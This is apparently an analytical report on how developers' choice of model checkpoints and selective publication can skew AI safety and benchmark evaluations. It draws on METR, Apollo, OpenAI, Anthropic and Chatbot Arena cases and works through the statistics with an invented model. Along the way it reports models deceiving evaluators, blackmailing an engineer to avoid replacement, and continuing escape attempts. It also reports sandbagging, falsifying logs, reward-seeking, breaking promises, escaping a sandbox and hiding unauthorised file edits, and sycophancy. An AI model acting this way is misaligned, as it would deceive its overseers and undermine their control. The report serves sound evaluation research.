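SecureBio had access to more versions: a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards on. OpenAI reports which version produced which result. The pre-release checkpoint scored 57.8% on the virology test, excluding questions it refused, and the helpful-only checkpoint reached 83% of the original performance when rebuilding published biological AI models. The UK institute reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its work on whether people can monitor Astra's reasoning, and that it had not completed the tests in which the model acts as an agent.

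OpenAI's own biology results in the card show how much a score can depend on how refusals are counted. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. Counting refusals as correct answers raised the score to 90%. Neither score is the model's true ability, but reporting only the first would have wrongly placed Astra below the warning level. OpenAI reports both and uses the higher one.

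A helpful-only version sometimes scores lower than the standard one. The helpful-only Astra scored 0.35 at predicting how mutations affect a human protein, while the standard Astra scored 0.40. The helpful-only version did better at predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, scoring 0.45 to the standard version's 0.42. These gaps are small and may be noise. Still, anyone who wants a cautious estimate should test both versions and use the higher score, as OpenAI did with the protein test.

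OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so a chart of progress across releases may not compare the models that people first used. Some errors are also accidental. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because someone had misconfigured the test.

### METR's pilot with four companies

Every engagement so far followed a launch, so the developer's release schedule determined what outsiders saw and when. To change this, METR proposed in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) to assess each company periodically as a whole, instead of one model at a time. METR tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out the terms.

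The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Companies could not delay METR's assessment until a better-behaved checkpoint was ready for a May launch, or substitute the previous month's tests if they had just launched a model. But they knew the dates in advance and could still plan around them, for example by starting a worrying training run in late March. A four-week window is short enough to make this possible, though delaying a large run has serious drawbacks, so a company would need a strong desire for a good result.

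Each company had to give access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including the raw reasoning. This covers internal models that launch testing misses. The company still decides which model is its most capable, which can be unclear when one is better at coding and another at research. METR also received non-public information about each model's capabilities, how staff used it and the pace of progress, which would make it harder to pass off a second-best model as the best. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), this breadth of access let METR state its conclusions without caveats that earlier projects had needed.

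The next term, by contrast, let a company leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information in the report. METR wrote a private report for each participant before that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's findings about itself and then decide whether to appear in the public report. If six companies joined, the two with the worst private reports dropped out, and METR published an accurate account of the other four, the industry would look safer than it is. Nothing suggests that this happened in the pilot, but METR has not revealed whether any company left, and could hardly do so without defeating the term's purpose.

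There is a decent case for letting companies withdraw silently from a first attempt. METR needed them to hand over their best unreleased models under a process with no precedent, and joining is less risky for a company that can leave quietly. The public probably learned more from four participants who were free to leave quietly than it would have from one or two who were not. The case gets weaker each time the exercise is repeated, because the companies know what they are agreeing to.

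Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this was subjective and that some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note. Redaction is less of a threat to the overall conclusion than silent exit, because METR had seen the missing material before drawing it. It is a bigger problem for readers asking about a single company, because they can't tell whose model was responsible for an anonymised incident. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

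METR kept control of the text. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, whereas OpenAI did have that right over the GPT-5.6 Sol post. But METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected the result. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. Because METR disclosed this, readers can take it into account when they weigh the findings.

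METR ran a second exercise from August to October 2026. When exercises recur in fixed windows, a company can't drop out as quietly, because people will ask why it appeared in one report but not the next.

### Models that never appear

All of this evidence concerns models that developers chose to submit and results that somebody chose to publish. Within those limits, reporting has improved. In 2024 readers argued about which checkpoint had produced a score, but by 2026 the better reports gave the checkpoint, the filters and sometimes the exact dates. The evidence is much less useful for judging how often developers pick a flattering version, because that would require knowing what else they could have submitted.

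METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports going back to March 2023. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with the model's developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic, most recently for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The other three cover Chinese models that METR tested without the companies' involvement. Google and Meta took part in the pilot, but neither has a model report on the list. xAI doesn't either, although METR names it among the companies that have provided access. Perhaps that access was only to public models, or perhaps METR had no time to write anything up, but readers can't tell the reason from a list of published reports.

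Asking developers directly doesn't always help. In the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, xAI said clearly that it had commissioned no outside testing of its model before release. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, answered that it had, but then explained that it intended to share its model with independent organisations it preferred not to name, so nobody outside the company can check its answer.

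Evaluators often can't fill the gap because they have promised confidentiality. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, which covers unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a codename. These precautions against leaks are sensible, and developers would share less without them, but they also mean that most of METR's own staff could not say how many unreleased models METR had looked at. A developer that showed four candidates to four evaluators and launched the one with the best results could leave the same public record as a developer that had only one candidate.

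## Measure how much checkpoints differ

A developer gains from choosing among four candidates only if they behave differently. The evidence that they often do comes mostly from developers who tested one model repeatedly during training. How much the versions differ depends heavily on the behaviour. Between a late training checkpoint of o3 and the version OpenAI released, one kind of misbehaviour almost disappeared, while another became about six times as common.

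### Apollo's test of Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. The snapshot also tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed. Apollo did not believe the snapshot could cause a catastrophe, but advised against deploying it "either internally or externally" because it schemed so often where deception was useful. Anthropic printed Apollo's summary in the system card, but the summary contains no rates for these behaviors.

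Anthropic had seen much the same in its own tests, and thought the main cause was that the early snapshot obeyed almost any system prompt. In simulations, early candidates would order fentanyl and stolen identities on the dark web, or advise on attacks against infrastructure, if the system prompt directed them to. Most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", so an over-obedient model was bound to do badly in them.

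While investigating, Anthropic found that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the only cause, and fixing the problem took several kinds of changes to training. Anthropic also wrote that over-obedience explained Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely", so some of the deception remains unexplained.

The system card shows what happened to each group of tests once the model was finished.

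| Test | Who ran it | Early snapshots | Release checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and deception scenarios | Apollo | More deception than in any model Apollo had studied | No results |
| System prompts for harmful apps, such as one selling sham medical products | Anthropic | Complied almost every time | Back to the much lower rate of earlier Claude models |
| Conversations with an auditing agent | Anthropic | Several concerning behaviours | 414 conversations, with results that reassured Anthropic |
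| Continuing an escape that seems to be under way | Anthropic | Usually continued | Still largely present |
| Dangerous capabilities | Anthropic | Tested on many snapshots | Generally repeated |

Anthropic repeated its own tests, but the card reports no rerun of Apollo's. Anthropic still believed that the released model would behave in Apollo's scenarios roughly as other deployed models did. It based this belief largely on results from the auditing agent, an AI that played the user, wrote system prompts and simulated tools. The agent worked from 207 written instructions, some of which set up temptations much like those in Apollo's tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored the conversations.

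That is decent evidence, but a rerun would have been better. Anthropic wrote the instructions, and one of its models did the grading. Anthropic had also used a few prompts from the auditing agent in training meant to remove the problems. It expected this to have little effect on the result, and added instructions that approached the same problems in other ways.

The card also contains a result that counts somewhat against Anthropic's belief. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of a scenario where it learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, even when the replacement shared its values. Earlier Claude models did this less often. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement, which makes it a poor guide to ordinary use. But Apollo's scenarios were artificial too, so the released model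 still behaved differently from its predecessors in at least some tests of this general type.

Anthropic gave Apollo a snapshot with a serious fault, then published Apollo's resulting advice against deployment in the document that accompanied the launch. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers show outsiders only their best version, since a company trying to look good would have waited for the repaired one. The early checkpoint probably made the released model look worse than it was, whereas o1's near-final checkpoint made the released o1 look less capable at hacking than it was. Publication hurt Anthropic less than it might have, because the company could add that it had fixed most of the problem. It is unknown whether Apollo would have changed its advice after testing the release checkpoint.

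When testing for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic found that some snapshots did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomy. It gave its decision-makers the scores from every snapshot, so they could see if an earlier one had scored higher than the final one.

### From o3's training run to the released model

OpenAI trained o3 with reinforcement learning on difficult tasks before giving it any safety training, and kept checkpoints from that stage. In March 2026 it published a study of how often those checkpoints reasoned about being graded or monitored, a behavior it calls metagaming. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during the run, although the training included no such tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

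The study also compares the last of these checkpoints with the version of o3 released to users. The log test pressures the model to falsify records that exceed a permitted limit. The sandbagging test, like the one Apollo gave GPT-5.5, checks whether the model fails on purpose when a high score would block its deployment.

| Test and measure | Late training checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
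| Logs: misaligned actions | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Logs: metagaming | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Sandbagging: misaligned actions | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Sandbagging: metagaming | 23.5% | 54.5% |

An outside group with only the late training checkpoint would have greatly overestimated log falsification and underestimated sandbagging. Later training can add faults as well as remove them. The improvement on logs is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had merely stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

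*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Apollo and OpenAI, examines that question for four checkpoints from the same training stage. It measures reward-seeking, the degree to which a model does what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and one that pursues its developer's intent behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends.

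The researchers generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, stating that OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one Python style and that users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of the checkpoint on these documents, which tends to make it treat their claims as true, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy uses the first style in 70% of its programs and the second copy uses it in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. For their main results, the researchers measured the gap in log-odds, which keeps it from shrinking when nearly all programs already use one style.

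They did this for three neutral choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks. They paired four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law) in all six combinations and ran each pair in both directions. That made 36 trained copies of each checkpoint, which they ran on 14 coding tests. Averaged over the tests, the grader's advantage grew from the early to the late checkpoints in all of its pairings. The pairings without the grader stayed flat or moved comparatively little, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to any authority.

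Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish the task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, compared with 9% when the documents reversed these roles. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points at the early checkpoint to 78 at the late one. A second honesty test, on falsified reports, showed the same pattern.

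An ordinary count of broken promises would have revealed much less. Before any training on fake documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, and the early one broke its promise well over 40% of the time. Two checkpoints can do badly on a test for different reasons, and those reasons affect how each will behave when nobody is grading it.

Højmark and colleagues found some support for the method by trying it on models they had trained to please one authority. It usually identified the right one. The main exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers also checked whether the trend arose because later checkpoints absorb the documents better. Neither this nor the several other alternatives they checked adequately explained the trend. But all four checkpoints predate safety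 training, so the 87% is not a direct measurement of the o3 that people used.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, cites related evidence from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5. The card reports that, as training went on, the model increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward. This is awareness of grading, which does not necessarily lead to reward-seeking.

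### Rare failures in Claude Mythos Preview

The average rate of incidents can be low for every version of a model even when the worst incidents are concentrated in some versions. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents when its staff used several versions of Claude Mythos Preview before its limited release in April 2026. One version escaped a secured test computer as instructed, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Another gained the ability to edit files it had no permission to edit, and made sure the changes would not show in the project's history. The most severe incidents all involved earlier versions, before Anthropic made some of its most effective changes to training.

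Anthropic's automated audits during training had not revealed how serious this was, because they don't imitate long sessions on networked computers well. On tests that isolate a model's inclinations, every version looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6. The cover-ups occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing. A tester would need about 300,000 interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing one event at that rate. For comparison, the audit of the final Claude Opus 4 used 414 conversations.

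Differences this rare show up only in heavy use, so a fair comparison requires that each version be used a similar amount. A new version that staff have used for a week has had fewer chances to misbehave than one they used for two months. Anthropic's changes to training are a plausible reason why the final version produced no clear cover-ups, but less use could also explain this.

Outside groups also tested an early snapshot of Mythos Preview for hacking. It completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no model had done before. A success like this is useful evidence even if the checkpoint is old, because later training rarely removes a skill completely.

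### Versions that differed in public

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with scores from a preview version. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle test, measured 75.7% for the preview, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. The version OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% at medium effort. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model, tuned for chat and using less computation. Unlike the preview, it had not trained on the test's public examples.

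Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, showed a similar drop. OpenAI had reported about 25% in December, while the research group Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released model. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computation or better tools, and the two tests also covered different sets of problems. Newer models have since passed all these scores, but the episode shows that one model name can cover versions with very different results. A company has an incentive to test its strongest version when advertising ability, but it may not when testing for dangerous capabilities, where the strongest version would be the cautious choice.

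On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that people were already using. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with some users. A few expert testers had felt that something was off, but none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Any outside test of GPT-4o done in March would have been out of date by the end of April, even though nobody had chosen a version to impress the testers.

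### Where checkpoints barely differed

Other measurements hardly changed between checkpoints. Throughout the training of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran classifiers over the model's written reasoning to find statements it seemed to know were false. The rate was under 0.25% in the final results and similar earlier in training, even when the model was behaving erratically. In a coding test with an impossible task, OpenAI found metagaming in 62.1% of samples from o3's late training checkpoint and 58.3% of samples from the released model.

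In another OpenAI test, the model fills in a private survey about the powers it wants and can then give a safety board a falsified copy. Its rate of misaligned actions rose and fell during reinforcement learning but ended close to where it started, and it was high throughout. The upward trend in reward-seeking was clear on short Python problems and the promise-breaking task, but Højmark and colleagues got mixed evidence on two other coding tests and don't know why.

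Checkpoints often differ more on a behaviour when the training between them addressed it. Claude Opus 4's obedience to harmful prompts fell sharply after Anthropic worked on it. Its tendency to continue an escape persisted, and Anthropic says ordinary training barely penalised it and targeted fixes came very late. The rise in o3's sandbagging is a reason not to rely too heavily on this pattern. Published cases probably exaggerate the typical difference, since developers have more reason to investigate a snapshot that behaved strangely than one that behaved like the snapshots before and after it.

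### Estimate the spread from a few checkpoints

An evaluator with access to three or four checkpoints can roughly estimate how much the choice of checkpoint matters. It should ask for checkpoints from before and after each major change in training, plus the release checkpoint. Testing evenly spaced checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning would not have predicted the steep fall in falsified logs, because the fall came after that training. The evaluator should test each checkpoint on the same tasks, with the same settings and number of runs.

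Some of the variation between the results will be due to chance. Suppose each of k checkpoints gets n runs, and checkpoint i misbehaves at rate p_i. The evaluator calculates the variance of the k rates (dividing by k − 1) and subtracts the average of p_i(1 − p_i)/n, the variance expected from chance alone. The square root of the remainder estimates the real spread between checkpoints. If the remainder is zero or negative, the test has not detected a difference.

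Take Tern, the invented model, and suppose that Alder supplies four weekly checkpoints. Each gets 200 long assignments, and the evaluator counts concealed failures.

| Checkpoint | Concealed failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May | 4 of 200 | 2% |
| 5 June | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| 12 June | 6 of 200 | 3% |
| 19 June (release) | 20 of 200 | 10% |

The variance of the four rates is 12.7 squared percentage points, and chance accounts for about 2.3 of that. The square root of the remaining 10.4 is 3.2, so the rates of Tern's checkpoints have a standard deviation of roughly 3 points around an average of 5%, after removing chance variation. An evaluator who saw only the May version would have reported 2%.

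Four checkpoints give only a very rough estimate of how much the rates vary. If the rates follow a bell curve, the 95% range for their spread runs from about 2 to 13 points. Testing more checkpoints would narrow this range more than running more assignments on the same four, which would help only a little. If the rates rise or fall steadily, the evaluator should report the trend instead, since a single figure for the spread would make a predictable change look like random variation.

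The main obstacle is getting access to intermediate checkpoints. Apollo Research describes two ways to provide it: the developer can run a fixed set of the evaluator's tests on the checkpoints and send back the transcripts, or the evaluator can query the checkpoints itself and follow up on anything odd. Apollo prefers direct access but thinks developers could start running fixed tests at once. Both can be done during training, so most of the work need not delay a launch. Developers would mainly worry that competitors could train on a large collection of the model's raw reasoning. Apollo suggests keeping the work on machines the developer controls and limiting how much data can leave them.

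## Calculate how far a chosen result can mislead

Suppose Alder tests several versions of Tern and publishes only the lowest rate of concealed failures. Usually, that rate is low partly because the version really does conceal failures less often than the others, and partly by chance. A model's answers vary from run to run, and any set of assignments happens to suit some versions better.

Retesting the same version on fresh assignments removes the effect of luck, because the new rate will on average equal the true one. A real difference between versions survives retesting, but it misleads only when customers get a different version from the one Alder chose. If Alder releases the chosen version, the published rate describes what customers get. Testing the version in use on fresh assignments deals with both problems.

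An evaluator who has results from several checkpoints can estimate how much of the top scorer's lead is luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a study of AI systems that improve by testing candidates and keeping the best-scoring one, subtracts chance variance from total variance, as in the Tern calculation. Dividing the result by the total variance gives the share of the lead that should survive a retest.

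For Tern, chance accounted for 2.3 of the 12.7 squared percentage points of variance, so about 82% of any lead over the average should be real. The 29 May version scored 2%, 3 points better than the average. It should score about 2.5% on a retest, while the release checkpoint should score about 9%. Retesting the May version would therefore hardly change the misleading figure.

### The best of several runs

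When all the runs measure the same thing and their chance errors follow a bell curve, the expected luck of the best run depends only on the number of runs. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact formula, which for the best of N runs becomes

N × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x. The formula weights each possible value of the best run by the chance that one run lands there and the other N − 1 land lower. It multiplies by N because any of the runs could be the best. The result is 0.56 standard deviations for two runs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27, so the first few extra runs help a developer most.

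Take a version that really conceals failures in 10% of assignments, and test it on 200 of them. The standard error, which is the typical chance error in one measured rate, is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or about 2.12 percentage points. The lowest of ten runs will on average come out 1.54 standard errors too low, at 10 − 1.54 × 2.12, or about 6.7%. (The bell curve exaggerates slightly with counts this small, and an exact calculation gives 6.9%.)

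| Runs | Standard errors below the truth | Lowest rate, independent runs | Lowest rate, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 5.8% | 7.0% |

Chance affects scores less in larger tests. With 800 assignments, the standard error halves and the lowest of ten runs averages 8.4%. In a smaller test, Tern's hacking score was 11 out of 40, or 27.5%, with a standard error of 7 points. If 27.5% were the true rate, the lowest of ten independent runs would average about 17%.

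The same calculation applies when a developer reports the worst of ten runs. This makes the model look more dangerous than it is, but overestimating a dangerous capability is safer than underestimating it.

This bias can appear even when nobody hides anything. Economists call it the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the idea to SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks, on which two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%. With that many models, the leaders' scores probably reflect both ability and luck, so they would probably drop a little on new tasks.

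### Similar checkpoints tend to be lucky together

The last column of the table is for runs whose errors are related. If every checkpoint is tested on the same 200 assignments, an unusually easy set makes them all look better than they are, and choosing among them does not increase that error. The correlation ρ measures how closely the errors move together, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when they are identical.

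Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, model the error in each checkpoint's score as a part shared by all checkpoints plus a part unique to that checkpoint. If the errors of different checkpoints have correlation ρ, the unique part has a standard deviation √(1−ρ) times that of the whole error. Only the unique part differs between checkpoints, so the amount that chance is expected to add to the best score shrinks by the same factor. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 71% of what it would be with independent errors, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 32%.

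It is easy to use the wrong correlation. Yang and Chen fine-tuned several versions of a small Qwen2.5 model and tested them on two benchmarks, one with 14,042 general-knowledge questions and one with 1,319 mathematics problems. When all the questions were pooled, the correlation between versions was 0.90. But the score they were studying weighted the two benchmarks equally, so the smaller, noisier benchmark accounted for 91% of the score's chance variation, and the correlation on that score was only 0.46.

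The first figure implies that luck raises the score of the best of 27 versions by about 0.6 standard errors, and the second implies about 1.5. Yang and Chen also got 0.92 for the combined score when they treated subjects, rather than individual questions, as the source of chance variation. An evaluator should therefore decide whether it wants to generalise to new questions or to new subjects, then calculate the correlation for the score it will publish.

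### The chance of at least one pass

Many safety results are either a pass or a fail. If an unsafe version passes one run with probability p, it passes at least one of N independent runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose Alder's policy allows at most 13 concealed failures in 200 assignments. A version with a true rate of 10% will pass a single run about 6% of the time. The chance of at least one pass rises to 44% over ten runs and 79% over 27. Correlation between the runs lowers these figures, but they stay above 6% unless the runs are identical.

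This makes a pass much weaker evidence that Tern is safe. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Tern has the 10% rate and a 70% chance that it has a 3% rate, which would nearly always pass. If Alder ran the test once and Tern passed, the chance that Tern is unsafe falls from 30% to about 2%. If Alder ran the test ten times and published one pass, the chance falls only to 16%, and with 27 runs it falls only to 25%.

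Outsiders rarely know N, so Yang and Chen ask how many hidden attempts there could be before a result stopped being good evidence. At a true rate of 10%, a single run produces nine or fewer concealed failures about 0.35% of the time. Alder would need 15 independent runs before the chance of getting such a result by luck exceeded 5%, so nine failures in 200 is fairly good evidence of a lower true rate unless a reader suspects 15 or more hidden runs. For four failures in 200, reaching the same chance would take thousands of runs. The May version of Tern had four, so luck is a very poor explanation for its low rate, but that version isn't the one on sale.

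The ordinary margin of error is sometimes a bigger weakness than hidden attempts. Yang and Chen examined an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, testing 394 claims that one model beat the model ranked just below it. In 391 cases, the gap was too small to rule out chance even if the developer had tested only one version. A reader should check the margin of error before looking for hidden attempts.

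### Twenty-seven private versions of Llama 4

The best-documented case of private best-of-N testing comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popularity. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model that scores 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model under false names and published only the score of the version they preferred.

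To identify the private versions, the researchers collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had trained them. They found 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. The models' answers about who trained them can be wrong, but the leaderboard's operator did not dispute the count when it listed the paper's errors.

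#### The simulations

Singh and colleagues prove that the expected best score of two or more equally good versions is higher than the expected score of one, as long as the scores vary. The size of the gain is less clear from their simulations, because they report about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Their appendix is more useful because it separates luck from real differences. They estimate a standard error of 6.34 points after 3,000 votes. With 50 identical versions, they estimate that choosing the highest-scoring one raises the score by 17.7 points, entirely through luck. If the versions' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimated gain rises to about 56 points.

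Both figures are somewhat too high because they use the approximation √(2 ln N), which gives 2.80 standard deviations for N = 50. The exact value is 2.25, which reduces the gains to about 14 and 47 points. In the second case, about 43 of the 47 points are real and would remain if the chosen version were retested, while the other 4 or so are luck.

Another simulation compared two families of models, one slightly weaker on average. The weaker family ranked higher on the leaderboard when its developer could test many versions privately and the other developer submitted only one.

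#### The live experiments

Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names, without telling the operator. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points. With that much error, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. The test still shows that a developer can gain a few places by submitting the same model twice.

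The second experiment used two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Chance alone would produce a 38-point gap only a few per cent of the time, so some of the gap is probably real. But a single pair is little evidence of the usual spread between candidates.

Private testing also gives a developer more of the site's prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with different amounts of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts. Its win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, stayed about the same. Training for one test can thus raise that test's score without making the model better elsewhere, and so can choosing versions by that score.

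### The operator's reply

Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and argued that the gain disappears as new visitors vote. It pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It also denied giving large developers special treatment, saying that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many versions as Arena's systems could handle.

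The most important objection, made in the operator's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, is that the simulation doesn't separate real differences between versions from luck. A leaderboard is partly meant to help developers find their best model, and a developer that releases that model deserves the score.

The operator has the better case on luck. Its figure of 11 points is close to the 14 points from the exact calculation, and both are far below 100. But the bias from luck disappears only if new votes replace those the developer used to choose the version. If 2,000 new votes are added to the 3,000 old ones, an 11-point bias falls to about 7 points.

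When the versions really differ, the operator's defence holds only if the released model is the chosen one and a high score means more than pleasing the site's voters. Meta broke the first condition during the period that Singh and colleagues studied. The fine-tuning experiment is a reason to doubt the second. A developer choosing from 27 versions will tend to get the one those voters like most, which may not be the most accurate or the safest.

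### The Maverick that Meta did not release

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on the leaderboard, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then corrected himself because he had missed that the experimental version was not the model Meta had released. The standard version ranked 32nd when the leaderboard added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle* (2025). The Decoder noted that tiny margins often separated models on the leaderboard, so the drop in rank probably exaggerates the drop in quality.

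The leaderboard's operator said Meta should have stated more clearly that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* quotes a Meta spokesperson's reply that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". Meta had disclosed the difference, but in a phrase that even a careful reader could overlook.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the interview. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and was critical of Meta in general, but he was in a good position to know what the team had done.

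More votes would have measured the experimental version more accurately, but readers would have learned no more about the version they could download. External safety tests would have the same weakness if a developer gave each evaluator whichever version did best, though nobody has shown that a developer has done this.

### What the leaderboard's rules now cover

Singh and colleagues asked the operator to publish every tested version's score permanently and to limit each developer to a small number of private versions at a time, such as three. The operator made a more modest promise. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the operator would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes after release.

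Arena's rules on substitution have since become stricter. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, requires a developer that wants a score published before a model is generally available to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can retest the model. Arena also marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version, regardless of how many private votes there are.

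These rules would probably have prevented the Maverick confusion, but they do much less about hidden attempts. Developers may still test several unreleased versions, and the operator shares those results only with them. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun, but a developer can withdraw an unreleased model partway through if it sees early signs of a bad result, which is another source of selection.

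The rules matter more for safety than they did in 2025. Arena launched an Alignment Index on 8 October 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. The index measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims that a task is complete. A developer that chooses a flattering version could now make its model look more trustworthy as well as more popular.

### What silence shows

The corrections so far assume that the developer has published a result. Often a developer has published nothing about a risk, and the reader has to decide what to infer from that.

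Two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, showed separately in 1981 why silence should be hard to maintain, through a process economists call unravelling. In a simple example, five developers have models that misbehave 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of the time. Each knows its own rate and can prove it at no cost, and everyone knows this. If all five stay silent, readers will assume the average, 6%, so the developers at 2% and 4% do better by publishing. Readers then assume that the remaining three average 8%, so the developer at 6% publishes too. That leaves an average of 9%, so the developer at 8% publishes. Only the developer at 10% is still silent, and readers can infer its rate.

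It requires readers to know that each developer has a result. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that information can stay hidden when readers don't know this. A developer with a bad result can stay silent and look the same as one that never ran the test.

Suppose readers think there is a 30% chance that a model is unsafe and a 60% chance that its developer has run an accurate test. The developer publishes good results and hides bad ones. Out of 100 such models, 30 are unsafe, and their developers are all silent because they either hid the result or never ran the test. Of the 70 safe models, 42 have published results and 28 were never tested. In total, 58 developers are silent and 30 of them have unsafe models, so silence raises the probability that a model is unsafe from 30% to 52%.

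The general formula is π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − q)), where π is the prior probability that the model is unsafe and q is the probability that the developer ran the test. With the same 30% prior, the answer depends heavily on q.

| Probability that the developer ran the test | Probability that a silent developer's model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 30% | 38% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 100% | 100% |

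Proof that a test took place is therefore valuable even if the result stays secret. Readers who learn that an evaluator had the model for two weeks and that no result appeared should be much more worried than if they had heard nothing. But if outsiders can find out about tests and draw this conclusion, a developer that fears a bad result may avoid testing unless something else obliges it to test.

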